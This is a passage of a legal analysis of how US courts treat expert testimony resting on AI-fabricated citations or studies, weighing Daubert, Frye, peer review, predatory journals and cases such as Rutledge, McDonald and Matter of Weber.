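Bernstein accused the court of relying on cases from before the amendments and of substituting its own view for Cote's despite the deferential standard of review. He objected most strongly to its statement that gatekeeping protects jurors from testimony outside ordinary scientific discourse, which it called "junk science". Much unreliable testimony is better than junk but still inadmissible under Rule 702. His criticism of the statement is sound, but the court applied a higher standard than the statement implies, since it upheld the exclusion of two well-qualified experts for faults in their reasoning.

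Tortini's *Acetaminophen* (2026), a series on a legal blog that is fiercely critical of the decision, adds that the court quoted condition (b) but never applied it. The series also checked the court's citation of a 2021 analysis of six European studies, which the judges had used to show that earlier research found higher risks at higher doses. *Tortini* traced this claim to three older papers. One did not study autism, another reported that dosage could not be evaluated because mothers had trouble remembering it, and the third counted weeks of use. The court described the 2021 paper accurately, but the evidence behind the paper's claim about dose was weaker than a reader of the opinion would suppose.

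The court refused the defendants' request to reconsider its decision, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*. *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, predicts that the decision will let more expert testimony reach juries, though the decision binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

Other appeal courts have enforced the amended rule more firmly. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of a medical expert in a weedkiller case and held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admission. That contradicts Vanaskie's use of the "liberal thrust". In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages because the trial judge had admitted an expert's testimony that earlier licensees agreed to a particular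 royalty rate. The appeal judges read the licences, found that they did not support him, and held that his testimony lacked sufficient facts or data. A scientific paper is harder to interpret than a contract, but a judge who can check an expert's claims against a licence can also find that a cited article does not exist.

Bernstein considers the general trend since 2023 positive, despite *Rutledge*. But Lowenstein Sandler reports that at an October 2025 hearing on the heartburn drug Zantac, Judge Adalberto Jordan of the Eleventh Circuit called the line between the judge's role and the jury's "unintelligible".

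*Rutledge* gives little help to an expert with invented references, even in the Second Circuit. The court protected Baccarelli because he had read real studies and interpreted them as other scientists also had. No scientific community defends citing articles that do not exist. The court's ruling on another expert, the pharmacy professor Stan Louie, is more relevant to fake citations. Louie wrote that three studies had found double the risk of diagnosed autism and ADHD after more than 28 days of acetaminophen. Two of them covered ADHD diagnoses but not autism, and the third did not cover diagnoses at all. The court upheld his exclusion, writing that "it is proper to exclude testimony that mischaracterizes a study".

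That sentence covers misdescribed sources, and there seems to be little reason to treat nonexistent ones more leniently. But it does not require exclusion for every error. Louie's errors concerned the 28-day threshold that was the point of his testimony, and the court was deciding only whether Cote had acted within her discretion.

The ruling on Robert Cabrera, the other excluded expert, bears on whether a judge can sensibly strike a citation and keep the rest. Cabrera found that all but one of the Bradford Hill criteria supported causation, but he did not explain how much weight he gave each. A reader who rejected one of his findings could not tell whether his conclusion still held. A judge who removes a false source from a report faces the same difficulty if the report lists its evidence without saying which conclusions depend on which sources. An expert who explains how he weighted the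 evidence has a much better chance of keeping his opinion admissible.

### Can the expert correct the report?

In *Kohls*, Minnesota argued that "excusable neglect" justified filing Hancock's corrected declaration after the deadline. The plaintiffs replied that the correction would change the declaration's substance and prejudice them. Provinzino did not resolve the dispute because excluding Hancock had made the request moot. *Kohls* is therefore weak authority for a general ban on corrections.

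The argument for allowing corrections is that courts should decide cases on the best available evidence. A client who did nothing wrong may have no other expert, and experts will be slower to admit mistakes if an admission can only hurt them. But a party that can always correct its report has little reason to check it first, and leaves its opponent to find the errors. Corrections can also be unreliable, as the one in *LeDoux* was.

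More basically, an expert cannot have based an opinion on an article he found only after writing the opinion. Drug & Device Law Blog's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026) argues similarly that, in *Rutledge*, a biological mechanism proposed by another expert could not show that Baccarelli's opinion was reliable unless Baccarelli had relied on it in forming that opinion. Likewise, a genuine study that happens to support Sawyer's conclusion would not show that he had reached it reliably.

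Judges should therefore look at what the correction changes. Correcting the title and authors in a citation to an article the expert had read, as Anthropic could have done in *Concord*, does not change the opinion or its basis, so a court has little reason to refuse. Deleting an unimportant background reference is also harmless. Replacing a nonexistent study with a newly found one comes closer to offering a new opinion, and federal procedure normally bars such late expert material unless the delay was substantially justified or harmless. If there is time before trial, a judge could allow the replacement on condition that the proponent pays for a second deposition, at which the opponent can ask when the expert first read the new source.

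Hancock had a stronger case than most for being allowed to correct his declaration. He wrote his points before GPT-4o added the references, so he may well have had real articles in mind. If he did, a corrected declaration would have shown what he had based his points on. A judge could have tested this by asking him which articles he had meant to cite.

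## Does peer review still show that a study is reliable?

Peer review shows that a few specialists found a paper's methods and conclusions plausible, but not that anyone carried out the study, because reviewers rarely see the records that would prove it. Reviewers missed fraud long before language models existed, but inventing a convincing paper now takes much less work, and some journals will publish one without review. A judge can therefore infer less from publication today than in 1993, when the Supreme Court listed peer review among the *Daubert* considerations.

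### What reviewers check

A journal's editors first decide whether a submitted paper suits the journal and looks sound enough to consider. If so, they send it to scientists who work on the subject, according to the National Academies' *How Science Works* (2025), a chapter of the new edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The reviewers recommend accepting, rejecting or changing the paper, and the editors decide. The process usually takes many months.

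The lawyer William Childs estimates in *Predatory Journals, Retractions, and Manipulation* that peer reviewers spend an average of perhaps a couple of hours on a paper, though the surveys he cites date from 1990. They assess whether the methods suited the question and whether the conclusions are reasonable, but they don't repeat the experiments, and they usually see the analysed results rather than the raw data. The journal *Nature* asks reviewers to comment on a paper's references, but they can do that by naming overlooked earlier work, without looking up every entry. That may be why most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues tracked from preprints into journals were still in the published versions.

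In the solvent case, a reviewer of the study of 4,000 imaginary mechanics could ask whether the analysis adjusted for age, smoking and blood pressure. She would have no reason to call the mechanics' employers. If the fabricator had generated plausible records and run a standard analysis on them, she would find answers to all her questions in the paper. The paper might get through review more easily than an honest study, because real data have gaps and oddities that reviewers ask about.

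Leading journals have the same weakness. A 2006 paper in *Nature* on the cause of Alzheimer's disease allegedly contained manipulated images. According to the National Academies, its results were not questioned until 2021, when a lawyer for investors commissioned an outside scientist to investigate the research. For sixteen years, an expert could have cited the paper without any warning from the journal. *Nature* attached a warning in 2022 and retracted the paper in June 2024.

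### Journals that skip the review

Courts often acknowledge that peer review is imperfect, but Childs complains that they seldom ask what kind of review a particular paper received. "Peer-reviewed" can mean anything from months of criticism by leading specialists to no review at all. Predatory journals, at the bottom of this range, charge authors a fee and publish their papers without the advertised review. Jeffrey Beall, the librarian who coined the term in 2010, had in mind junior academics who need publications to keep their jobs. Childs worries that expert witnesses and the lawyers who hire them can use the same journals deliberately.

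Several hoaxes have shown how little some journals check what they publish. In 2013, John Bohannon described sending a paper about a cancer treatment made from lichen to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors instead. The paper's experiments were hopelessly flawed and its author was fictional, but more than half of the journals accepted it. John McCool placed a case report about "uromycitisis," a fictional disease from an episode of the television comedy *Seinfeld*, in a urology journal published by MedCrave. A couple of months later, Childs asked an expert witness whether he was familiar with *Seinfeld*. The witness had supported his view of a plaintiff's condition with his own article in another MedCrave journal.

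These stories prove that some journals publish without meaningful review, but they don't show how often experts rely on such journals. Childs also warns that many open-access journals are excellent and that light review is hard to distinguish from none. A journal's absence from an index is a good reason to look more closely, but a listing is little evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed a given paper. When Childs looked in 2024, PubMed's journal list had 53,750 entries, about ten times as many as its more selective component, Medline, had covered the year before. Most of MedCrave's journals seemed to be missing from even the longer list.

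### An expert's report becomes its own support

*McDonald v. Secretary of Health & Human Services* (2023) is the clearest example of a court examining this problem. The claimant sought compensation under a federal no-fault program for vaccine injuries. The sole question was whether Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, can cause chronic fatigue and related symptoms. Her expert, the rheumatologist Arthur Brawer, filed four reports. He argued that silicone-containing ingredients in the vaccine were toxic and that his own peer-reviewed publications, which he didn't identify at first, established this.

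One of them, which Brawer wrote alone, appeared in the *International Journal of Vaccines and Immunization*. Its publisher, Sci Forschen, was on Beall's list of potentially predatory publishers. The journal received the article on 14 April 2020, accepted it less than two weeks later, and published it five days after that. Proper review at that speed is possible, as Childs concedes, but unlikely.

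An opposing expert argued that seven of Brawer's articles came from predatory journals, and that one of those journals had published Brawer's first expert report as an article, which Brawer then offered as support for the opinion in the report. If that is right, the article added no evidence because it repeated Brawer's own reasoning, and a judge who counted both would be counting one opinion twice.

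The chief special master, who decided the claim, rejected the articles as unreliable because they had "questionable legitimacy as independent, reliable items" of peer-reviewed work. He did not rule on whether the journals were predatory. *McDonald* is only indirect authority on admissibility, because special masters in the vaccine program hear cases without a jury and are not bound by the Federal Rules of Evidence. But his approach would work equally well under Rule 702. He had to decide only whether the articles gave the opinion independent support, and did not have to prove that anyone had committed fraud.

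Judges consider peer review under *Daubert*, which gives experts a reason to publish articles that support their testimony. In *Newkirk v. ConAgra Foods* (2010), a federal judge excluded David Egilman's testimony that diacetyl, a food additive, caused a lung disease, partly because his theory had not been peer reviewed. Egilman then published an article on the possible link in a journal where he was editor-in-chief. He disclosed his role in the litigation and thanked the article's peer reviewers. The reviewers may have been rigorous, but a judge would need to know who chose them before giving the article much weight.

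The acetaminophen litigation has produced a related dispute. Andrea Baccarelli, the families' main expert in *Rutledge*, was the senior author of a review that linked use of the drug in pregnancy to developmental disorders. According to Tortini, the blog hostile to the *Rutledge* decision, the families' lawyers had paid for a substantial amount of the work in the review. The published article disclosed that Baccarelli had served as an expert for the plaintiffs but, according to the blog, not that he had been paid for some of its content. This complaint is milder than the one in *McDonald* because nobody disputes that the underlying studies are real. It still suggests that a judge should check whether an apparently independent review began as an expert report, especially now that a chatbot can turn a report into a journal article in minutes.

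### Has a court excluded testimony over a machine-fabricated study?

None of the leading rulings on AI and expert witnesses excluded testimony because a published study was machine-fabricated. In *Kohls*, *Valsartan* and *LeDoux*, the main problem was citations to articles that did not exist. In *Concord*, the citation was faulty but the article was genuine. A less prominent ruling may have excluded testimony on this ground, because many trial court decisions attract little notice.

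Childs found few signs that courts were considering the wider problem. In September 2024, he searched the legal database Westlaw for the phrase "predatory journal" and found no reported opinion that used it. The search was narrow and evidently missed *McDonald*. He did find one brief, in the Texas case *Wu v. Lumber Liquidators*, that attacked an expert partly for relying on publications in a predatory journal. The appeals court upheld the expert's exclusion without mentioning that argument.

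A ruling of this kind might not mention AI. An opponent who showed that the 4,000 mechanics never existed would not need to show whether a person or a program made them up, because the study would contribute no facts or data under Rule 702 either way.

### The case for dropping peer review

Gross and LaCroix (2024), in *Expert Witness Standards Must Consider Peer Review Crisis*, asked courts and the federal rules committee to reconsider whether peer review should count at all. The two lawyers rely mainly on the replication crisis, the discovery that many published results do not reappear when other researchers repeat the work. They cite research in which fewer than 30% of social psychology studies, about half of cognitive psychology studies, and about 67% of studies from the journals *Nature* and *Science* replicated. They conclude that peer-reviewed studies have a high known rate of error,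 which is itself a *Daubert* consideration. They discuss AI briefly, warning that authors could use it to mass-produce poor papers or could fail to check its output for hallucinations.

The figures are alarming, but they do not show that peer review is uninformative. To determine that, a judge would need to compare reviewed studies with unreviewed ones. Suppose that half the reviewed studies in a field replicate. Review is a useful signal if only a fifth of the unreviewed studies would replicate, but worthless if half would. Gross and LaCroix give only the rate for reviewed studies. Failed replications are also usually due to chance, weak methods or different conditions rather than fabrication, and rates from psychology may not apply to toxicology.

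Their complaint about inconsistency is stronger. They point out that judges rarely explain why they give peer review much or little weight, and often seem to decide on admissibility first. In *Danhoff v. Fahim* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court reversed an expert's exclusion, holding that the lower courts had focused too strictly on his lack of published support. That same summer, a federal judge in California excluded an opinion about a DNA testing method that had not been peer-reviewed.

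Gross and LaCroix also cite a study of criminal appeals which found that *Daubert* did not significantly change how often courts excluded experts. They infer that peer review does not predict admission, but the study compared overall exclusion rates, so it provides little evidence about any single factor. They call it a "large 2022 study", but their footnote dates it to 2002.

### One Zantac expert, two rulings

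Two courts treated a lack of peer review differently in lawsuits by thousands of people who claimed that the heartburn drug Zantac had given them cancer. The same expert offered nearly identical testimony in federal court in Florida and in state court in Delaware. The federal judge excluded him in 2022, partly because he had designed new experiments for the litigation that "did not follow any preexisting, peer-reviewed experimental designs". In May 2024, the Delaware trial judge let him testify, calling the lack of peer review "fodder for cross-examination, not exclusion".

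That contrast has since disappeared. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the trial judge in Justice LeGrow's *In re: Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation* (2025). The court unanimously held that a trial judge must act as a gatekeeper when a party challenges the sufficiency or reliability of an expert's opinion, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Court Sides With Zantac Makers on Cancer Claims* (2025). The trial judge had believed that Delaware law required a "liberal thrust" in favour of admitting experts, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony*. The special master in *Valsartan* used the same phrase when he admitted Sawyer.

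The reversal weakens the example as an argument against the peer-review factor. The two trial judges disagreed about peer review, but they also had different ideas about how strict a gatekeeper should be, and that alone could explain the opposite results. Removing peer review from the list of factors would not have made them agree. The federal judge's concern was also sensible, because when an expert invents a procedure for a lawsuit, it matters whether anyone outside the lawsuit has examined it.

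### Do the other factors make up for it?

The usual reply to Gross and LaCroix is that peer review was never decisive. The Supreme Court said so in *Daubert*. Tortini calls peer review "a crude proxy" for validity and argues that nothing in *Daubert* or Rule 702 supports admitting an expert just because she relied on peer-reviewed studies. On this view, the law needs no change, but judges should give publication less credit and look harder at testing, error rates, standards and acceptance in the field.

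The reply works well when there is a large body of research. If ten independent teams had studied the solvent and nine had found no extra kidney disease, the toxicologist would have to explain why she preferred the tenth. The fabricated study's publication in a good journal would not be enough to support her opinion. The National Academies advise judges that a scientific consensus rests on many investigations, not one paper.

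Peer review works less well on the narrow questions that lawsuits often raise. For example, there may be only one study of aircraft mechanics exposed to a particular solvent. If that study is fabricated, a judge who asks whether anyone has tested the theory will find that the study reports a test, and one who asks about the error rate will find a confidence interval that the fabricator calculated. The judge may then be relying on the same false source for considerations that are supposed to be separate.

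Dropping peer review entirely would also have drawbacks, because the factor still helps a judge identify an untested idea that an expert has shown only to the lawyers. The rules committee could not simply delete it, since it appears in the *Daubert* opinion and not in the text of Rule 702. Judges could make a more modest change by asking what the reviewers did, rather than accepting the words "peer-reviewed" as enough to show that a study is reliable.

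### What the Reference Manual tells judges

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual* gives judges good reasons to be cautious about peer review. In one chapter, Michael Weisberg and Anastasia Thanukos write that reviewers "usually cannot detect scientific fraud". They warn that journals' standards vary in ways that only specialists may notice, and that some journals exist to promote a particular viewpoint. They also advise against using a journal's prestige as a shortcut. Leading journals look for surprising results, so their papers may be more likely than routine work to test risky ideas.

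The previous edition was blunter, calling peer review "practically useless for catching outright fraud". The new chapter does not discuss AI-written papers, paper mills or predatory journals by name. The Manual covers AI separately, in Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A judge who consults the chapter on science about a suspicious article will therefore learn that fraud gets past reviewers, but not that businesses sell fake papers or that some journals only pretend to review submissions. Tortini's *How Science Works in the New Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* similarly argues that the chapter should have gone much further on predatory journals.

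The blog, though partisan, also correctly identified a basic statistical mistake in the chapter. The glossary defines a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no effect) could be true given the results. A p-value is actually the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. This is a small example of the limits of expert review, because the mistake is visible on the page, unlike invented data, and still appeared in a guide that two national institutions prepared for judges.

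### Looking behind the publication

The quickest check is to search for a retraction. The Retraction Watch Database is free to search but incomplete. An expert can easily miss a retraction, because retracted papers stay online with a notice attached and other scientists keep citing them. The National Academies recommend that judges disallow expert testimony based on retracted science.

Treating a retracted paper as unreliable is a sensible starting point but too broad as a fixed rule. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism and ethics violations, which do not necessarily make the data false. A judge should read the retraction notice to find out what went wrong, then decide whether the expert's remaining sources are enough. Assuming that a paper is reliable because it has not been retracted is riskier. A search that finds no retraction shows only that nobody has yet exposed a problem and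 persuaded the journal to act, which took about eighteen years for the Alzheimer's paper.

Software can flag some suspicious papers earlier. The Problematic Paper Screener searches for "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" in place of "artificial intelligence", which suggest that a program reworded someone else's text. This method is likely to miss newer fakes, because a current chatbot would use the normal term.

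A party can subpoena a journal's records to learn how it reviewed a paper, but courts have protected them. In 2008, while defending lawsuits over its arthritis drugs Bextra and Celebrex, Pfizer subpoenaed the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and the *Archives of Internal Medicine* for the peer reviews of papers about the drugs. It did not ask for the reviewers' names. JAMA's editor-in-chief, Catherine DeAngelis, testified that disclosure would cause a "severe decline" in the number of people willing to review. A federal court in Illinois found her account "quite dramatic" but refused Pfizer's request. It held that Pfizer had not explained how the comments would lead to admissible evidence, and that disclosure would compromise peer review, which depends on confidentiality.

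A federal court in Massachusetts refused a similar request to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year, although it thought the comments were relevant. It relied on the harm to the journal and the protection that federal courts in the region give journalists. An Illinois appeal court also protected a journal in *Gibbons v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2023). A Zantac plaintiff wanted to know why JAMA had turned down one version of an article about the drug and later published another with a weaker conclusion about cancer. The court held that a state peer-review privilege covered the records, although the Illinois federal court in the Pfizer case had rejected the same privilege.

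Childs thinks these rulings leave room for a party to ask about the review process when it suspects there was no real review. In the earlier disputes, nobody doubted that JAMA and the *New England Journal* had reviewed the papers, and the parties wanted to read the reviewers' comments. Childs would start by requesting a log that gives the number of reviewers, their general qualifications, how long the review took, whether it was anonymous and how extensive the comments were. The journal could keep the names and comments confidential, and the party could ask for more if the log looked suspicious. When the article is the expert's own and the journal looks predatory, Childs would also send the journal written questions. If nobody can find the company to serve it with legal papers, that is also evidence.

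This proposal would have been useful in *McDonald*, where a log might have shown whether anyone reviewed Brawer's article in the two weeks before the journal accepted it. As Childs admits, it depends on a lawyer becoming suspicious. It would also do little about a fabricated study in a genuine journal. The log for the study of 4,000 mechanics could show a genuine four-month review, with three qualified reviewers and ten pages of comments.

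To check that study, the toxicologist's opponent would need the underlying records, such as the ethics approval, the employers' agreement to take part and the individual test results with names removed. A party can subpoena researchers in the United States, though a judge may limit a request that is too burdensome or would expose patients' medical details. A party often can't compel authors abroad to produce records. Ignoring a request for data doesn't prove fraud, because honest researchers also lose files and protect their patients' privacy. But the toxicologist's side has the burden of proof. If her estimate of a doubled risk comes from that study alone and nobody can confirm that the mechanics existed, a judge who has specific reasons to doubt the paper could fairly find that she lacks sufficient data.

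## Can general acceptance be faked under the Frye test?

A party could fake general acceptance with invented or mass-produced papers, but probably only for an obscure method that nobody on the other side knows well. Judges also look for signs of acceptance that are much harder to invent, such as independent laboratories that use the method. A more serious weakness is that the Frye test concerns only whether scientists accept a method, so a judge who applies it may never consider whether the studies an expert used with that method are real.

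### How a party proves general acceptance

New York judges do not hold a hearing on every expert. Aguiar notes in *An Analysis of the Frye Standard* that a judge may admit even novel science without one. If the opponent gives the judge reason to think an opinion is unreliable, the burden shifts to the proponent to show that scientists in the field generally accept the method behind it. Illinois's version of Rule 702 also puts the burden on the proponent and limits the test to new or novel methods.

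In *People v Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, explained what the proponent must prove. Prosecutors had used DNA evidence to link Cadman Williams to the gun from a fatal shooting in the Bronx. The city medical examiner's laboratory had copied tiny traces of DNA more times than usual, then run the results through a program it had written itself. The trial judge admitted this evidence without a hearing. The Court of Appeals held that this was a mistake but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

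The proponent must show a consensus, which requires more than "some support" for an opinion but less than unanimity. Judges can find evidence of a consensus in articles, textbooks, laboratory standards and earlier rulings. If those do not settle the matter, experts testify at a hearing. A survey of people who work in the field would arguably be better evidence than a count of papers, because it measures the community's views directly. According to vLex's *New York's Frye Test for Novel Scientific or Other Expert Evidence*, expert opinion alone can be enough, so a persuasive witness might not need any literature, real or fake.

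The jury may never see the articles that persuaded the judge. Kessler (2024) explains that New York lawyers can use scientific literature at trial only during cross-examination, and only if the expert recognizes the work as authoritative. A lawyer who has found real studies that contradict an expert therefore can't question her about them in front of the jury unless she accepts them as authoritative, so it is safer to raise them with the judge beforehand.

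### Manufacturing a consensus

Suppose that a company sells a test that supposedly measures twenty years of solvent exposure from a single tooth. Nobody outside the company uses it, but the aircraft-parts cleaner's lawyers want it in evidence. The company could make the test look accepted in five steps:

1. Its staff use a language model to write a dozen papers with invented measurements, each about a different trade, and place them in journals that barely review submissions.
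2. They publish a review article that summarizes the dozen papers and cites many more that do not exist. Other authors copy the references, and some of the nonexistent papers acquire entries in Google Scholar.
3. An expert gives the judge a list of 40 "peer-reviewed" publications, which the judge can count in a minute but would need weeks to read.
4. The expert points out that nobody has published a criticism of the test. This is true, because nobody outside the company has noticed it.
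5. The judge finds the test generally accepted, and other judges rely on that ruling instead of holding their own hearings.

The last two steps do not require AI, and New York judges have reasoned in similar ways about genuine research. In *People v Wakefield* (2022), a murder case, the disputed method was TrueAllele, a program that uses a form of AI to separate mixtures of DNA. Six forensic journals had published articles about the program, and there had been about 25 validation studies, most of them co-authored by Mark Perlin, who founded the company that makes it. The trial judge held a full hearing, and the defence called no expert. The judge counted the lack of critical work in the program's favour, and the New York Court of Appeals upheld his decision to admit the results.

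Nobody in *Wakefield* suggested that the studies were false. The lack of criticism was also reasonable evidence of acceptance, because the program had existed since 1999 and forensic scientists had had years to find fault with it. A lack of criticism of the tooth test would be no evidence of acceptance, and a judge can distinguish the two cases only by asking who has read the papers.

*Williams* shows how one weak ruling can spread. About ten trial judges had found the laboratory's DNA technique acceptable, but all of them relied on a single earlier decision, which had relied largely on the laboratory's own support for its process. The Court of Appeals gave the repetition no weight. But it still allowed judges to rely on a "single, sound, prior judicial opinion", so a ruling based on fake papers could influence later cases until somebody examined it.

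A retraction might also come too late. In New York, appeal judges review a Frye ruling based on the scientific knowledge at the time of the ruling. If a journal withdrew the tooth papers a year later, the company's opponent could use the retraction in the next case but might not be able to on appeal.

### What fake papers cannot supply

The Court of Appeals in *Williams* was troubled that the laboratory was the only developer and the only user of its program, an arrangement the court called "an invitation to bias". It wanted support from people "with no professional interest" in the program's acceptance. Such support is probably the best protection against a fabricated literature, because a chatbot that invents authors cannot also produce a state crime laboratory that uses the method every week and will send someone to testify about it.

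TrueAllele had that kind of support. Virginia used it for all its forensic casework, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, used it to examine reference samples for other laboratories. Four of the 25 validation studies did not involve Perlin. Two of those four may not be fully independent, because they came from the New York State Police laboratory, which had tested the evidence in the case and whose staff testified for the prosecution. The tooth test would have no supporting studies left if a judge set aside those by people with an interest in it.

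Real opposition is also hard to erase. Williams's lawyers filed a sworn statement from an expert and ten articles and comments that questioned the DNA technique. According to the title of one article, the technique had yet to achieve general acceptance. Forty fake papers supporting a method would still leave ten genuine criticisms in place, and a judge who compared the authors might be suspicious that only the critics worked at known laboratories.

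The need for consensus also gives a dishonest opponent an opportunity. The opponent only has to raise enough doubt about a method, sometimes even an old one, to get a hearing, and does not have to prove that scientists reject it. According to FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Bruce Biggs*, a Brooklyn judge ordered a hearing in December 2025 on matching shell casings to a gun, a technique that courts had accepted for decades. The defence had cited critical reports from the National Academy of Sciences and a presidential advisory council, among others.

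Those reports are genuine, but ten invented ones might have the same effect if nobody checked them, and it would be easier to fake a controversy than a consensus. The damage would probably be limited, because the proponent could call scientists at the hearing who had never heard of the supposed critics. Still, a poor defendant or a small company might not be able to afford those witnesses.

### Whose acceptance counts?

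The Frye test requires general acceptance within a community, so much depends on which community the judge chooses. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple-murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to show jurors an AI-enhanced version of a bystander's ten-second phone video. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the original was already in evidence. The defence expert argued that the original was blurred and low-resolution.

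Film-makers widely use the Topaz Labs enhancement software. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that Judge Leroy McCullough held that their acceptance did not count, because the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the software. That choice of community makes sense because a film-maker wants a clear picture and may not mind some invented detail, but a jury needs to know what the camera recorded.

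McCullough also objected that the enhanced video could lead to a trial within a trial about the software's "non-peer-reviewable-process", as SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports. His reasoning would exclude even many articles from the wrong field, real or fake, although his ruling did not concern fake studies or require him to decide how to count publications.

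This protection fails if the proponent can define the community as the people who already believe in the method. The tooth test's supporters could call themselves specialists in "dental exposure science", publish their own journal and agree unanimously. Lawyers already argue about such boundaries. In *Biggs*, prosecutors complained that an earlier judge who had limited firearms testimony had chosen the wrong community. A judge faced with the tooth test should look to toxicologists in general, who have the knowledge to evaluate it and no reason to favour it.

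### The gap once a method is accepted

The toxicologist in the solvent case can do a Bradford Hill analysis, a method her field has long accepted. If her analysis includes the fabricated study of 4,000 mechanics, the judge has no obvious reason under the Frye test to examine that study, because nobody disputes her method.

New York courts can also examine foundation, which is whether the expert used accepted methods properly in the particular case. In *People v. Brooks* (2018), reproduced by FindLaw, the Court of Appeals called the Frye inquiry "separate and distinct" from this question. According to the New York Appellate Digest's summary of the rule, the judge can hold a pretrial hearing on foundation and ask, in words borrowed from *Joiner*, whether there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. On this ground, a judge could exclude an opinion that depends on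 a nonexistent study.

Illinois gives its judges less discretion. In *Donaldson v. Central Illinois Public Service Co.* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the test for general acceptance already covers a method's reliability, and it left disputes about the underlying data mostly to the jury. An Illinois expert who uses an accepted method but relies on a false source is therefore more likely to reach the jury than a New York expert with the same report.

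An opponent can also try to describe the method more narrowly. In *Sean R. v. BMW* (2016), a child's lawyers blamed his birth defects on gasoline fumes his mother had breathed in her car. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the Court of Appeals required the experts to use generally accepted methods to establish a harmful level of exposure, and they had not done so. It was not enough that toxicologists accept the study of exposure in general.

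The same argument could work against an expert who relied on a chatbot. Her method passes easily if the judge describes it as "reviewing the published research", but not if the judge describes it as "accepting summaries of studies that she never opened", which no scientific field accepts. The narrower description is fairer when the false sources support her conclusion, but not when a chatbot supplied only a few background references. New York courts also do not require literature that directly supports an expert's opinion. *Scientific Expert Opinion Need Not Be Based Upon Textual Authority* (New York Appellate Digest, 2013) describes a decision about an epidural injection in which an appeal court upheld testimony because it rested on accepted principles.

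### Matter of Weber

The best-known Frye ruling on an expert's use of a chatbot, *Matter of Weber* (Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, 2024), concerned financial calculations. The beneficiary of a family trust complained that his aunt, the trustee, had kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the trust would have earned if she had sold the property in 2004 and invested $250,000 in a Vanguard fund. Ranson cross-checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot but could not remember what he had typed or say what sources it had used.

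Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot to do the calculation on three court computers. It gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but Schopf thought any variation cast doubt on the tool's reliability. Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept the use of AI to draft expert reports, but he could not name a publication that said so.

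Schopf held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI before they introduce it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing. He contrasted Ranson's evidence with the evidence in *Wakefield*, where experts had explained the formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed articles. But he had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons. Ranson had included years before the trust owned the property, for example, and had skipped the analysis he called the industry standard. Another judge could therefore treat the passage on AI as unnecessary to the decision, and a county court's ruling does not bind other courts.

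In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, law professor Eric Goldman objects that Schopf did not need a special rule for AI. He compares the chatbot to a spreadsheet and argues that experts already have to show their work. That seems right for a calculation. A Frye hearing would establish whether financial experts generally accept Copilot, but the opponent mainly needed to know whether this calculation was correct.

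*Weber* does not decide what happens when an expert cites invented studies. Schopf's ruling covers evidence that AI "generated", and a reference list is usually part of the basis for an opinion rather than separate evidence. Even if the ruling did apply, a finding that toxicologists accept chatbots for literature searches would not show that ten particular articles exist. The case also shows a weakness in the test, because Ranson failed partly for being unable to name any publications, and Copilot could have given him a list that might have been fabricated.

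Judges applying *Frye* have little other guidance, since the four main rulings on experts' false citations all came from federal cases. The New York decision in *Biggs* came after *Weber* and *Puloka* but did not involve AI.

### Should courts simply follow the experts?

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would go further than *Frye*. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), he argues that *Daubert* sets judges and jurors an impossible task. Courts call experts because laypeople do not understand the subject, then ask laypeople to choose between the experts. He would replace the question "Does this solvent cause kidney disease?" with "Do scientists believe that it does?" If jurors found that the relevant community believed a fact, they would have to treat it as established.

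Under Frye, the judge decides whether a method is accepted, and jurors may then believe or ignore the expert who used it. Under Cheng's rule, jurors decide what the scientific community believes about the fact itself, not the method. Frye also excludes evidence when scientists are divided, which usually helps defendants, while Cheng would let the jury decide as it does now.

Contaminated literature would affect some of the types of evidence Cheng proposes for showing consensus more than others. Reports by bodies such as the National Research Council should remain reliable, because their members know the field and deliberate over many studies. Systematic reviews are more exposed, since a reviewer may unknowingly include a fabricated study. Cheng also suggests mapping citations between papers. The tooth company's papers could distort such a map by citing one another, though a cluster that no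 outside paper cites would look suspicious.

Cheng rejects an exception for cases where the experts seem obviously wrong. He argues that laypeople cannot reliably spot bad science and would find too many exceptions, and he cites research on predicting dangerous behaviour, in which statistical formulas became less accurate when clinicians could override them. His argument is good for disputes about statistics or study design but much weaker for invented sources, because a juror needs no scientific training to understand that an article does not exist. An exception for proven fabrication would fit his reasoning, but jurors would still have to go back to the experts to learn what scientists would believe without the fake study.

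The more serious problem concerns narrow questions. If the study of 4,000 mechanics is the only one on this solvent, there is no consensus to follow. Under Cheng's proposal, the question would then go to the jury as long as a reasonable juror could find a basis for the theory, and a convincing fake study would easily provide one. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman, who writes the blog Tortini, objects more generally to the loss of judicial screening. In *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, he points out that four Supreme Court decisions and a major revision of Rule 702 all endorsed such screening.

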